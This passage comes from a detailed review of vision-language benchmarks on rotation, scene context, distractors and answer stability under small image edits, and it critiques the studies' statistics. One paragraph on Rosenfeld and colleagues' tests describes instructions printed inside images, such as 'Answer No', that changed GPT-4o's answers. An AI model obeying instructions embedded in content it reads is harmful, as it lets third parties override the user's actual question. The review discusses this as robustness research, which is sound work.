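| Molmo-7B-O (2024) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

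Molmo got a perfect score at 0 degrees by calling every picture upright, so a high score in that column doesn't show that a model can detect rotation. The scores at 180 degrees are more informative, and they show that GPT-5 and GPT-4o usually detected when a picture was upside down.

If a model always noticed that a picture was on its side but guessed the direction, its scores in the 90 and 270 degree columns would average 0.50, however strongly it favoured one direction. GPT-5 averages exactly 0.50, and every other model in the table averages less.

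### Clockwise and counter-clockwise

To test direction alone, Niu and colleagues showed models only the sideways pictures and asked whether each had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise. It was therefore right 289 times out of 600, slightly below the 300 expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also favoured "counter-clockwise" and was right 293 times.

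One of GPT-4o's written explanations suggests where its reasoning can go wrong. GPT-4o correctly located the sky on the right of a photograph of buildings that had been turned clockwise. It then stated that a counter-clockwise turn would put the sky on the right, when it would put it on the left. It also treated 90 degrees counter-clockwise and 270 degrees clockwise as different turns, though they are the same. In this example, the model recognised the parts of the scene and where they were, but misdescribed the rotation because it applied the wrong rule. A single explanation can't show how common this error is, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

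GPT-5 did much better when it had only two options, judging the direction correctly for 78 of 100 sideways pictures from the small set. With a similar step-by-step prompt in the four-way test, it scored 0.53 and 0.57 on the sideways pictures, an average of 0.55, so confusing the two directions can't explain all its errors. If it could still judge direction 78% of the time there, it must have identified a picture as sideways only about $0.55 / 0.78 = 71\%$ of the time, and called the rest upright or upside down. Niu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-5 often mistakes sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

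Niu and colleagues also report a count of GPT-4o's errors in the four-way test, but it conflicts with their main results. They write that over three runs GPT-4o mistook 459 pictures turned by 90 degrees for pictures turned by 270. There were 900 trials with pictures turned by 90 degrees, and the main results give 57% of them as correct, so GPT-4o can have made at most 387 errors of any kind on them. The overall pattern doesn't depend on this count.

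### How much 50 pictures can show

With 50 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score of 0.41 is about 0.27 to 0.55, and for its 0.59 at 270 degrees it is about 0.45 to 0.73. These intervals overlap, and the data don't establish that GPT-5 finds one direction harder than the other. They also don't establish a ranking of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose averages over the four angles are 0.70, 0.66 and 0.66. The gap of around 0.4 or more between these models and people on sideways pictures is far too large to be due to chance.

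The paper's own error figures for GPT-5 are smaller, at 0.03 and 0.04 for the two sideways positions, because they measure only how much the score varied between two runs on the same 50 photographs. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of photographs.

The photographs in the small set are also harder, because an annotator had found their orientation doubtful. GPT-4o was tested on both sets, and on the 300 photographs it scored 0.99, 0.69, 0.93 and 0.19. The easier pictures raised its scores at 0 and 180 degrees by about 0.1 but hardly changed the sideways ones. More photographs would narrow the margins of error, but there is little reason to expect the sideways failure to disappear.

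Quarter turns are also the easiest angles to describe. When Niu and colleagues turned each photograph by a random angle and asked models to estimate it in degrees, GPT-4o was wrong by 61 degrees on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 89, compared with 90 for random guessing. When they asked GPT-4o to choose from four ranges instead, its accuracy was 0.38, compared with an average of 0.70 for exact quarter turns. Some of this drop may come from where the ranges begin and end. If they start at 0 degrees, as the paper's example suggests, photographs tilted slightly to either side of upright fall into different ranges, the first and the last. Centring a range on upright would avoid this.

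### Judging how far an object has turned

OR-Bench, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tests rotation in depth about the vertical axis. Its pictures come from product scans on a turntable, with 72 views of each object at intervals of five degrees, so the correct angle is known exactly. For two views at angles $a_1$ and $a_2$, the rotation is the shorter way round:

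$$\theta = \min(|a_1 - a_2|,\; 360° - |a_1 - a_2|)$$

The researchers removed objects that look the same from every side, such as vases, and built 2,109 items from the remaining 73 objects. Five people answered a sample of 628 items. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 12 models and five of the eight tasks. The rough-size task has three options (less than 60 degrees, 60 to 120 degrees, and more than 120 degrees), and the exact-angle task has nine.

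| Viewer | Has it turned? | Rough size | More or less than 90°? | Exact angle | Pick the turned view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 56.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 97.9 | 53.1 | 40.3 | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.2 | 42.0 | 37.9 | 27.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 99.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 32.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 99.2 | 32.1 | 37.4 | 22.2 | 36.5 |
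| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 25.0 |

Most of the stronger models detected almost perfectly whether an object had turned. But when the right answer was "same orientation", the two pictures were the same file, so a model only had to detect whether the pictures differed at all, without identifying the difference as a rotation. Two photographs of an unmoved object under different lighting would make a better control.

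Qiu and colleagues' results support this reading. They asked whether rotating the first of two images could produce the second. Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 99.6% on detecting rotation in OR-Bench, answered yes for only 0.5% of the photographs that were rotated copies. These rotations were in the plane rather than in depth, so the two tasks aren't identical, but a model can clearly notice a difference without identifying it as a rotation.

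GPT-5.2 (2025) did far better on that question, accepting 99% of turned photographs and 85% of turned sketches. It accepted 70% of turned handwritten characters from 50 scripts and 53% of turned Times New Roman letters. This difference doesn't show that unfamiliar characters are easier than printed English ones, because GPT-5.2 also wrongly accepted 19% of pairs of different handwritten characters, compared with 5% of pairs of different printed letters. With both kinds of error included, its accuracy was nearly the same, at 76% for handwritten characters and 74% for printed letters. The characters were turned by 10 to 90 degrees and the photographs by 90 to 270, so the gap between letters and photographs may not be due entirely to their content.

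### Answers bunched at 0, 90 and 180 degrees

The nine angles in OR-Bench's exact-angle task are 0, 30, 45, 60, 90, 120, 135, 150 and 180 degrees, and each is the correct answer equally often. A third of a model's answers should therefore be 0, 90 or 180. The actual share was 99.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 98.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 91.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 82.0% for GPT-4o and 68.9% for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues call this canonical-angle collapse.

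Without the pictures, the three open models still gave one of these angles at least 97.5% of the time, so the bias comes largely from language. People write about turning something by 90 degrees far more often than by 135. Rounding can't explain the bias, because models that measured the angle and rounded it would answer "0" for 30 degrees and "180" for 150, but these models mostly answered "90" for both. Between 67 and 75% of all answers were 90 degrees, and only 12.9% of those were correct.

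Several of the scores match what a model would get by checking only whether the two pictures are identical. A model that answers "0" for identical pictures and "90" for all others is right for two of the nine angles, or 22.2% of the time, and four of the 12 models scored exactly 22.2%. In the rough-size task, which uses the same pairs of pictures, answering "less than 60" for identical pictures and "60 to 120" for all others gives 44.4%, because it is right for 0, 60, 90 and 120 degrees. Only GPT-5.4 and Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) scored higher, and Qwen2-VL-7B was ahead by only about one point. Compared with this rule, most of the models show no sign of estimating the size of a rotation, although their scores are above the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

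GPT-5.4 scored 53.1%, which is better than the rule would achieve, so "near chance" is too harsh for the strongest model tested. It still scored 36 points below people. People also found exact angles hard, but they made smaller mistakes, such as confusing 30 degrees with 45. Counting every wrong angle equally hides that difference, so it is worth also reporting the average error in degrees.

The researchers limited every answer to 32 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning. They also tested three open models with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The average score over all eight tasks changed by less than one point for two of the models and fell by 3.3 points for the third. They report no comparison for GPT-5.4, which may benefit more from longer reasoning.

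Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a wider range of questions. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, they tested 24 models with 33,656 multiple-choice questions about which way objects face, how they have turned and whether they are in their usual pose. The best scores were 54.2% on questions about broad categories and 45.0% on questions about precise angles. Models scored 30% lower on tasks that involved turning an object than on those that asked only about its current pose. The overall scores combine several of the tests in this section, so the breakdown is more useful.

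Any test of this kind needs a rule for symmetrical objects. In *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the error as the smallest angle between the model's answer and any orientation that looks the same as the correct one, so turning a plain round table about its vertical axis creates no error. They also separate orientation from location, since a model may locate a chair correctly without identifying which way a person sitting in it would face.

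### Predicting the turned view

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* introduced RotOutBench in June 2026 to test whether a model can work out what a picture would show after a 180 degree turn. Its main part is 342 strings of one to five characters, made only from b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. The turn swaps b with q, d with p, and 6 with 9. It also reverses the order of the characters, so "6b" becomes "q9".

Each model read the original string, read the turned string and, in a separate question, predicted the turned string from the original picture alone. Seven of the nine open models read at least 89% of both versions correctly, but no model predicted more than 6.1% of the turned strings correctly. With these characters, a picture of "6b" turned upside down is the same as a picture of "q9" the right way up, so the high reading scores aren't evidence that models can read upside-down writing.

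Even the few correct predictions may not involve any rotation. Some strings, such as "69" and "bq", look the same upside down, so a model that copied the original would get them right. There are six of these among the two-character strings and probably about three among the four-character strings, so copying every string would score 2 to 3%. Eight of the nine models scored 2.3% or less, and only MiniCPM-V-4.5 (2025), at 6.1%, did clearly better than copying.

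The failure isn't mainly visual, because the models did just as badly when given the string as text. Of the six models tested this way, four read every string correctly, but the best predicted only 3.2% of the turned strings. Explaining the rule in the prompt didn't help. In the examples the paper prints, the models often reversed the order but left the characters unchanged, answering "b6" for "6b". There is no human score for comparison, and some people would also struggle to turn five characters in their heads.

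A smaller part of the benchmark uses 68 pictures that show something different upside down. The models described the turned picture correctly in 41 to 59% of cases when they saw it, and in 9 to 26% when they had to predict it without seeing it. These figures are less reliable because the scoring accepts any answer that contains an approved keyword. LLaVA-1.5 (2023), the oldest model, scored highest at describing the original pictures, which is hard to believe given that it read only 13% of the strings.

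RotOutBench included only fairly small open models, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini family. The last column of the OR-Bench table partly fills that gap. There, the model sees one view of an object, reads an instruction such as "rotates 150° clockwise", and picks the result from four pictures. GPT-5.4 was right 37.5% of the time and people 87.2%. So the difficulty with prediction isn't limited to small models or to letters, at least up to the GPT-5.4 generation.

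### Asking two questions about one picture

A tester can separate recognition from spatial description by asking "What is this?" and "Which way is it turned?" about the same turned picture in separate conversations. If a model names a chair correctly but gets the direction wrong, it still recognised the object. A model that gets only the direction right may have relied on the floor or the sky without recognising the object. The tester should also show each picture upright, because a model that can't name the upright chair has a problem unrelated to rotation.

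The wording of a question can change whether it tests object recognition or an understanding of rotation. Qiu and colleagues found that models were more accurate when asked whether two pictures contained the same object than when asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. A model can answer the "same object" question by naming both objects and comparing the names, so a high score on it shouldn't count as evidence that the model understands the rotation.

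## Varying context

An object's context is everything else in the picture that could help someone identify it: the background, the neighbouring objects and the kind of place. A tester can change each of these separately. Moving a cat from a rug to a grey canvas changes the background, placing a food bowl beside it adds a neighbouring object, and pasting the cat into a picture of a swimming pool puts it in an unexpected place.

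Using context is often rational, and Bayes' rule shows when. Suppose the question is whether an office photograph contains a toy train. Let $r$ be the part of the image where the train might be and $s$ the rest of the scene. If the look of $r$ depends only on whether it contains a train, then

$$\frac{P(\text{train} \mid r, s)}{P(\text{no train} \mid r, s)} = \frac{P(r \mid \text{train})}{P(r \mid \text{no train})} \times \frac{P(\text{train} \mid s)}{P(\text{no train} \mid s)}$$

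A context test should look for errors in which the scene overrides clear visual evidence. Suppose one office photograph in 10,000 contains a toy train. If a blurred shape is 100 times more likely when a train is present, the odds of a train are still only about 1 to 100, so "no" is the better answer. If a sharp view is a million times more likely, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour, and the answer should be "yes". In an example of this error from *ORIC*, GPT-5 (2025) recognised the mouse in an office photograph but missed a prominent train.

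### Separating seeing from guessing

The basic design places the same object, at the same size and position, in an expected, a neutral and an unexpected setting. It also includes a copy of each setting without the object, to show how often the model names the object from the scene alone.

Suppose a tester pastes 100 different boats into harbours, onto plain grey canvases and into libraries, then asks a model "Is there a boat?" about each image and about the same background without the boat. The model might answer as follows.

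| Setting | "Yes" with the boat | "Yes" without the boat | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| Plain grey | 90% | 2% | 94% |
| Library | 70% | 1% | 84.5% |

The model's accuracy in harbours is barely better than guessing, because it also reports a boat in 90 of the 100 empty harbours. From the first column alone, it would seem to recognise boats best there. The results on grey canvases confirm that it can recognise these boats, and its success rate is 20 points lower in the library. The empty harbours must not contain a second boat on the horizon or the first boat's reflection, since either would make "yes" a fair answer.

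In one failure that Fan and colleagues print, Claude describes a fish gliding through a harbour, with moored fishing boats behind it. We can't tell from the reply alone which details came from the image and which Claude supplied because harbours usually have them. Asking about the same picture without the fish would help to separate them.

Merlo and colleagues' COOCo images come close to this design. They include copies of 1,862 photographs with the object removed, as well as copies with replacements that fit the scene to different degrees. Across open models including LLaVA-OneVision (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL (2025), accuracy was about 80% for the original objects, 50% for replacements that fitted well and 40% for the other replacements. Poor fit can't explain the 30-point gap between the originals and the well-fitting replacements, because both belong in the scene. The replacements may be harder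 to name. The 10-point gap between the two groups of replacements is a better estimate of the effect of context, though it also compares different objects.

Merlo and colleagues also covered parts of the images with noise. When they covered the surroundings, accuracy on objects that fit the scene badly rose steadily with the amount of noise. This is good evidence that the scene had been misleading the models, because the object itself hadn't changed.

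Covering the object with noise had the opposite effect. At moderate noise levels, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements, which suggests they were predicting what usually belongs there. But accuracy was similar when noise covered the whole picture, so some of the originals were probably just easier to make out.

### Backgrounds and altered letters in V²R-Bench

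When context varied, GPT-4o (2024) named 26.7% of Fan and colleagues' objects, its lowest score for any property, but read 79.9% of the arrows, its highest. Neither figure measures the effect of a background. Fan and colleagues give no separate accuracy for solid colours and scenes, and most models' context scores exactly match their orientation scores. They also report that answers varied with the content of the background, without saying how often. (Background words also affected language models that received the scene as text, though less.)

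Fan and colleagues' altered-letter task tests reliance on expectation more directly. They replaced some letters in fluent text with wrong ones and blurred the text to different degrees. A model that relies on expectation would give the correct word instead of reproducing the misspelling. They conclude that LVLMs tend to report what the context suggests instead of what is printed.

The paper never defines the score for this task. It gives each model one number for "visual dependency" and another for "knowledge dependency", and some of these exceed 1, so they can't be accuracies. They are most likely error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra characters relative to the length of the text. If so, visual dependency measures how far the model's output is from the printed text, and knowledge dependency measures how far it is from the corrected text, with lower numbers meaning a closer match.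 The table assumes this is correct and that level 0 means no blur.

| Model and comparison text | Blur 0 | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), printed | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o (2024), corrected | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2-VL (2024), printed | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-VL (2024), corrected | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

If this is right, both models mostly reported the printed letters when they were sharp and moved towards the expected words as the blur increased. This roughly follows Bayes' rule and counts against the claim that the models don't really read. GPT-4o was also closer to the corrected version when it received the altered text as typed characters (0.08, compared with 0.21 for the printed version). This is the opposite of Fan and colleagues' conclusion that language models are more faithful without images.

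A clearer score would separately count the altered words that a model gives as printed, corrects, or gets wrong in some other way.

### Adding distractors

Neighbouring objects can make recognition harder even when they carry no information about the target. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five open models from 2023. They put a three-digit number labelled "a" in the centre of a white image, scattered up to nine other numbers labelled "b", "c" and so on around it, and asked the models for the value of "a". They used 100 target numbers at each of two font sizes, with five random arrangements of the other numbers.

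Adding numbers lowered the scores of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B the most, while LLaVA-1.5 lost little. Qwen-VL-Chat had trouble only with the smaller font. These results are now dated, and the design has a confound that a new test should avoid. When the image contains only one number, a model can read it without using the label "a". The first distractor adds clutter but also requires the model to match a label to a number. Scattering plain shapes instead would add clutter without the matching task.

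A newer benchmark, I-ScienceQA, adds whole pictures and text as distractions to school science questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues built its 8,100 samples for *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They used Stable Diffusion to generate unrelated pictures, such as landscapes and abstract art, and GPT-3.5 to write irrelevant or contradictory text. In one example, "The Earth is actually flat" comes before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny.

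The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four scenarios: adding an unrelated image to a question that had no image, adding an unrelated image alongside a useful one, giving only an irrelevant hint, and inserting an irrelevant hint into a useful one.

| Model | Image added | Image joins a useful one | Hint added | Text inside a useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (2025) | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
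| GPT-4o (2024) | −0.5 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| InternVL2-26B (2024) | −2.0 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| InternVL2-2B (2024) | −4.6 | −3.3 | −9.1 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | −2.3 | +6.6 | −7.0 | −3.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that text generally distracts models more than images do. This holds for all 15 models with full results when the distraction appears alone. But when it appears alongside useful material, images harm seven of the 15 more than text does, so the claim is too broad. Small changes also mean little here, because each scenario has about 2,000 questions and GPT-4o's half-point loss amounts to around ten of them.

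The 6.6-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is odd, because an unrelated landscape contains nothing that helps answer a science question. Two reasoning models, VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA, also gained more than six points in the same scenario. The second image may have changed how the models formatted their answers, which would affect exact-match scores, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. Adding a separate image also differs from adding clutter within one, since a model that ignores an extra landscape could still fail to find a cat among cushions.

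### Misleading scenes

*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML in 2026, tests models with 624 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same multiple-choice question, but one contains a misleading cue, and at least one wrong option matches that cue.

There are six kinds of cue. Mirrors, occlusion and visual illusions involve the arrangement of the scene, and pictures of objects can pass for the objects themselves. The other two, look-alike objects (stools that resemble mushrooms) and confusing materials, have more to do with the object than its context. The overall score is therefore broader than a context score. Chen and colleagues summarise the damage as

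$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|\text{accuracy}_{\text{normal}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{misleading}}|}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{normal}}}$$

The table gives accuracy in percent. The normal figures are averages over the six categories.

| Viewer | Normal | Misleading | Mirrors: normal | Mirrors: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.8 | 98.2 | 100 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat (2025) | 82.9 | 63.8 | 85.6 | 70.2 |
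| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 79.7 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 84.4 | 62.5 | 86.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) | 85.0 | 58.2 | 91.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 73.1 | 42.1 | 73.1 | 29.8 |

Sensitivity was 23.0% for GPT-5 Chat and 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 1.6% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published figure is 22.0%, but its category scores imply about 25.6%, so it is doubtful that it was less sensitive than GPT-5 Chat.

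Two design choices probably enlarge the gap between models and people. About three quarters of the normal images are edited, while most of the misleading ones are natural photographs, and editing can make objects easier to pick out. Chen and colleagues also discarded 165 of the pairs that two small models had answered correctly. If GPT-5 Chat had answered all of those correctly, its sensitivity on the full collection would have been about 17%, still ten times the human figure.

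Longer reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the misleading images from 52.1% to 63.1% and GPT-5's by less than a point, but lowered SAIL-VL2-8B's by a point. In one example, the reasoning version of SAIL-VL counted the colours in its own description of some balloons instead of counting the balloons.

In about 4% of cases, a model was right about the misleading image and wrong about the normal one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "two" for a picture of two overlapping books, but it had apparently counted them as one book and a receipt as the second. Covering the receipt changed the answer. A right answer in a misleading scene can therefore be accidental, and covering the suspected cue is a simple way to check.

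### Unexpected objects and altered details

These tests are meant to detect errors like one in a 2023 example, where BLIP-2 captioned a skater on a wooden parquet floor as skating "on an ice rink". The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints the example.

*ORIC* measures how often such errors happen. In its 50-question study, which changed only the object in the question, four models' F1 scores (a balance of precision and recall) fell from 96–100 to 58–61. The drop is large but imprecisely measured, since 30 right answers out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 46 to 72%.

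The full benchmark is more informative, with 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. For the "yes" questions, GPT-5 selected smaller objects as unlikely given the names of the larger ones. For the "no" questions, CLIP selected absent objects that suited the scene. When tested, GPT-5 found 70.9% of the unexpected objects and rejected 88.6% of the absent ones, while Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) found 74.6% and rejected 84.7%. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage, because it had itself selected the unexpected objects as unlikely.

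Small size explains only part of the difficulty. GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects in the ordinary benchmark POPE but 84.3% of those in *ORIC*. It found 78.2% of the small objects in POPE and 67.9% of those in *ORIC*.

Altering one detail of a familiar object produces even lower scores. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, then asked five models to count the legs. The models averaged 2.12% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) was never right. The models could recognise the animals, or at least had learned how many legs such animals have, so the failure is in reporting the detail. Thin legs are also hard to see, which may be why the models did slightly worse on birds.

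*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) applies the same idea to five areas, comparing unedited images with copies edited to contradict what is usually true. It also counts how often a wrong answer is the one that would usually be correct. The table gives GPT-5's results in percent.

| Area | Unedited: correct | Edited: correct | Edited: usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of objects | 97.1 | 57.7 | 36.5 |
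| Counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Fashion | 67.8 | 44.3 | 54.5 |
| Industry | 72.6 | 85.1 | 14.5 |
| Medicine | 60.8 | 31.5 | 66.3 |

Nearly all the wrong answers on edited images were the usual answer. Industry is the exception to the overall drop, since GPT-5 did better there on edited images than on unedited ones. It may have been inclined to report faults, which would help with edited images and hurt with unedited ones.

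Newer models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible. In one scene, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what he had written, most of the models answered 114.

Ma and colleagues first ask each model every question without the image, to find its default answer. They drop the questions the model answers correctly this way, then ask the rest with the image and count how often it repeats its first answer.

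| Model | Correct with the image | Repeats its no-image answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 65.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 51.3% | 42.7% |

For the first three models, 87 to 90% of the errors repeat the earlier answer. If a model couldn't make out the picture and chose among the three wrong options at random, the figure would be about a third. Expectation therefore explains these errors much better than an inability to make out the picture.

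In the overall results, larger models repeated answers less often, although Ma and colleagues write that the problem doesn't improve with scale. The rate of repeated answers fell from 63.2% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 37.0% for the 72-billion version, and from 51.5% to 30.0% between the smallest and largest InternVL3.5 models. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its rate from 42.7% to 47.7%.

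### Whether an unlikely scene is a fair test

A model that uses the scene to identify objects may get more ordinary photographs right, so one can reasonably object that a test consisting entirely of objects in unusual scenes penalises a useful strategy. By Bayes' rule, even an ideal observer would make more mistakes on such a test than in everyday use.

The objection is strong when the object is blurred or mostly hidden, because "no train" may then be the best answer. It also has some force against tests that use five-legged animals, which few users will photograph. It is much weaker against Ma and colleagues' scenes, which can occur in real life, although image generators supplied some of the pictures. It fails when the image clearly shows the answer. People judged 98% of the misleading images in *MVI-Bench* correctly, so it is possible to rely on context and still recognise what is there.

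Some uses also depend on noticing exceptions. A system that reports what scans usually look like is no use for reading a particular scan. In a driving example from Chen and colleagues, a vehicle's perception system mistook the contents of an advertising billboard for real objects on the road and triggered emergency braking. In a factory where one part in 1,000 is defective, a model that calls every part sound is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the defects.

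A model that discounts what it expects to see can also raise many false alarms. Suppose one part in 1,000 is defective, and a model catches 85% of the defects but wrongly flags 5% of the sound parts. It will raise about 59 false alarms for every defect it finds. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it costs to inspect a part again, so an inspection test needs to include both ordinary and defective parts and report a separate error rate for each.

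## Extending the test to question answering and multi-step tasks

People usually ask vision-language models to do more than name an object. They might ask how many people in a photograph are wearing hats, which bar in a chart is tallest, or whether the cup is behind the laptop. Testers can vary the position, scale, orientation and context of objects in these tasks too, but both right and wrong answers are harder to interpret.

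### What a harder question changes

A model can answer some questions from general knowledge or a lucky guess, and this hides visual failures. Suppose a model picks up the necessary detail from the image with probability $v$, and otherwise still answers correctly with probability $g$. Its accuracy is

$$A = v + (1 - v)g$$

If moving an object lowers $v$ by 20 percentage points, accuracy falls by $20(1 - g)$ points. That is 20 points for an open question that nobody could guess but 10 for a yes/no question, so the same visual failure looks half as serious on the yes/no question.

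Questions with several steps amplify small losses in accuracy. To answer "How many of the seated people are holding a cup?", a model has to judge each person separately. If there are five people and the model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all five right 77% of the time. A variation that lowers its accuracy per person by five points, to 90%, lowers its chance of getting all five right by 18 points, to 59%.

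Harder questions also depend more often on layout, such as the order of objects or the direction of a chart's axis, so fewer of them keep the same answer when the tester flips or rotates the picture.

Multiple-choice options add a source of instability unrelated to vision. In *DARE*, Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić (2025) kept the image and question the same and changed only the four answer options. Scores fell by up to 33.6% when a model had to answer correctly with all three sets of options to get credit. Some fall is inevitable under this stricter scoring, but the result is another reason to keep the options fixed while the image changes.

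### Twenty-seven mild changes to each image

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of every image. Eight were shifted sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, and eight had borders added or cropped by the same amounts. Three were slightly shrunk, two were tilted by 30 degrees, and six had short text, such as *Answer "No"*, printed near the centre. The table gives their results on NaturalBench as percentages. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini on only the first 560 images.

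| Model | Answers changed | Images affected by any change | Images affected by shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 7 | 36 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) | 9 | 52 | 24 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 6 | 32 | 14 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (2024) | 7 | 36 | 14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 4 | 23 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 8 | 49 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14 | 93 | 19 |

GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from the printed texts, which on their own affected 92% of images. One of the six texts was an instruction to answer "I don't know", so a model that followed it would change its answer to every question. Following instructions printed in a picture is a security problem, but it doesn't mean the model failed to recognise anything. Without the printed texts, GPT-4o changed about 8% of its answers, much like the other models.

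The shifts are a fairer test of vision, and they changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19% of the 560 images, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Some of these changes may be random, because hosted models can give slightly different results even with random sampling turned off. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report how often the answer changed when the unaltered image was repeated.

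Printed texts affected 25% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's images, so they also contribute to its 36% figure. The other 21 changes must have affected between 17% and 36% of its images. LLaVA-1.5's low figures aren't good evidence of robust vision either, because its 336-pixel input shrinks a four-pixel shift in a 1,024-pixel image to 1.3 pixels.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* separates the effect of printed words from that of covering part of the picture. Text that named an answer option changed 19.2% of the answers from Qwen3-VL-2B (2025), compared with 6.4% for random strings and 4.3% for empty boxes of the same size. Most of the disruption therefore came from the meaning of the words.

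The type of question also mattered. On SEED-Bench, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one small shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of counting questions and 31% of questions about text, compared with 14% of questions about the overall scene and 15% of those labelled visual reasoning. Counts and letters are probably more fragile than the gist of a scene because they depend on small details. The stability of the reasoning questions is less reassuring, since the model may be answering some of them from general knowledge. Asking them again without the image would show how many it can answer that way.

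Tilting mattered most for documents. A 30-degree tilt affected 26% of images in DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned pages, compared with 14% of those in SEED-Bench.

### Stable answers are more often right

The link between stability and accuracy on NaturalBench is slightly stronger when the wording changes as well as the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues reworded each question ten times and translated it into 11 languages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer stayed the same under every visual and verbal change for 43% of questions, and it was right on 91% of those. Its accuracy on the other 57% works out at about 69%. By comparison, it was right on 88% of the questions where its answer stayed the same under the visual changes alone, and on 79% of all questions.

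Rosenfeld and colleagues report that 71% of questions were visually stable, but if visual changes affected 36% of images, only 64% should have been stable. They may have left some changes, such as the printed texts, out of one of the two calculations. The 71% figure needs checking before anyone reuses this result.

Stability in one model also helps predict whether another is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which questions stayed stable in the open models, then trained a simple classifier to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be correct. At 92% precision, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. Gemini was already right on 82% of all questions, so its accuracy was ten percentage points higher on the subset the classifier selected. The most likely explanation is that some questions are hard for every model.

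The answer changes reported in *Same Answer, Different Representations* fit the same pattern. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-2B's answers on SEED-Bench switched between right and wrong.

| Change to the image | Altered images | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 27,944 | 694 | 618 | −0.3 points |
| Border added or cropped | 27,944 | 725 | 642 | −0.3 points |
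| Plain scaling | 3,493 | 95 | 106 | +0.3 points |
| Scaling with padding | 6,986 | 232 | 181 | −0.7 points |
| Rotation | 6,986 | 390 | 262 | −1.8 points |
| Text naming an option | 10,430 | 685 | 881 | +1.9 points |

The gain from plain scaling is small enough to be chance. The gain from printed text comes from the test design. The text never named the option the model had already chosen, so when the model was wrong, one in three texts named the right answer. The texts had less influence than these figures might suggest, changing only 10.7% of the model's right answers.

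Wrong answers were much less stable than right ones. Shifts changed 6.2% of all answers, or about 1,730. The table accounts for 694 and 618 of these changes, and the remaining 420 or so were from one wrong option to another. So the model changed about 4% of its right answers but nearly 10% of its wrong ones.

When a wrong answer changed, it became right about 60% of the time, whereas a random switch among the other three options would be right a third of the time. The model often seems to have scored the right answer and one distractor almost equally, so a shift of a few pixels was enough to change its answer.

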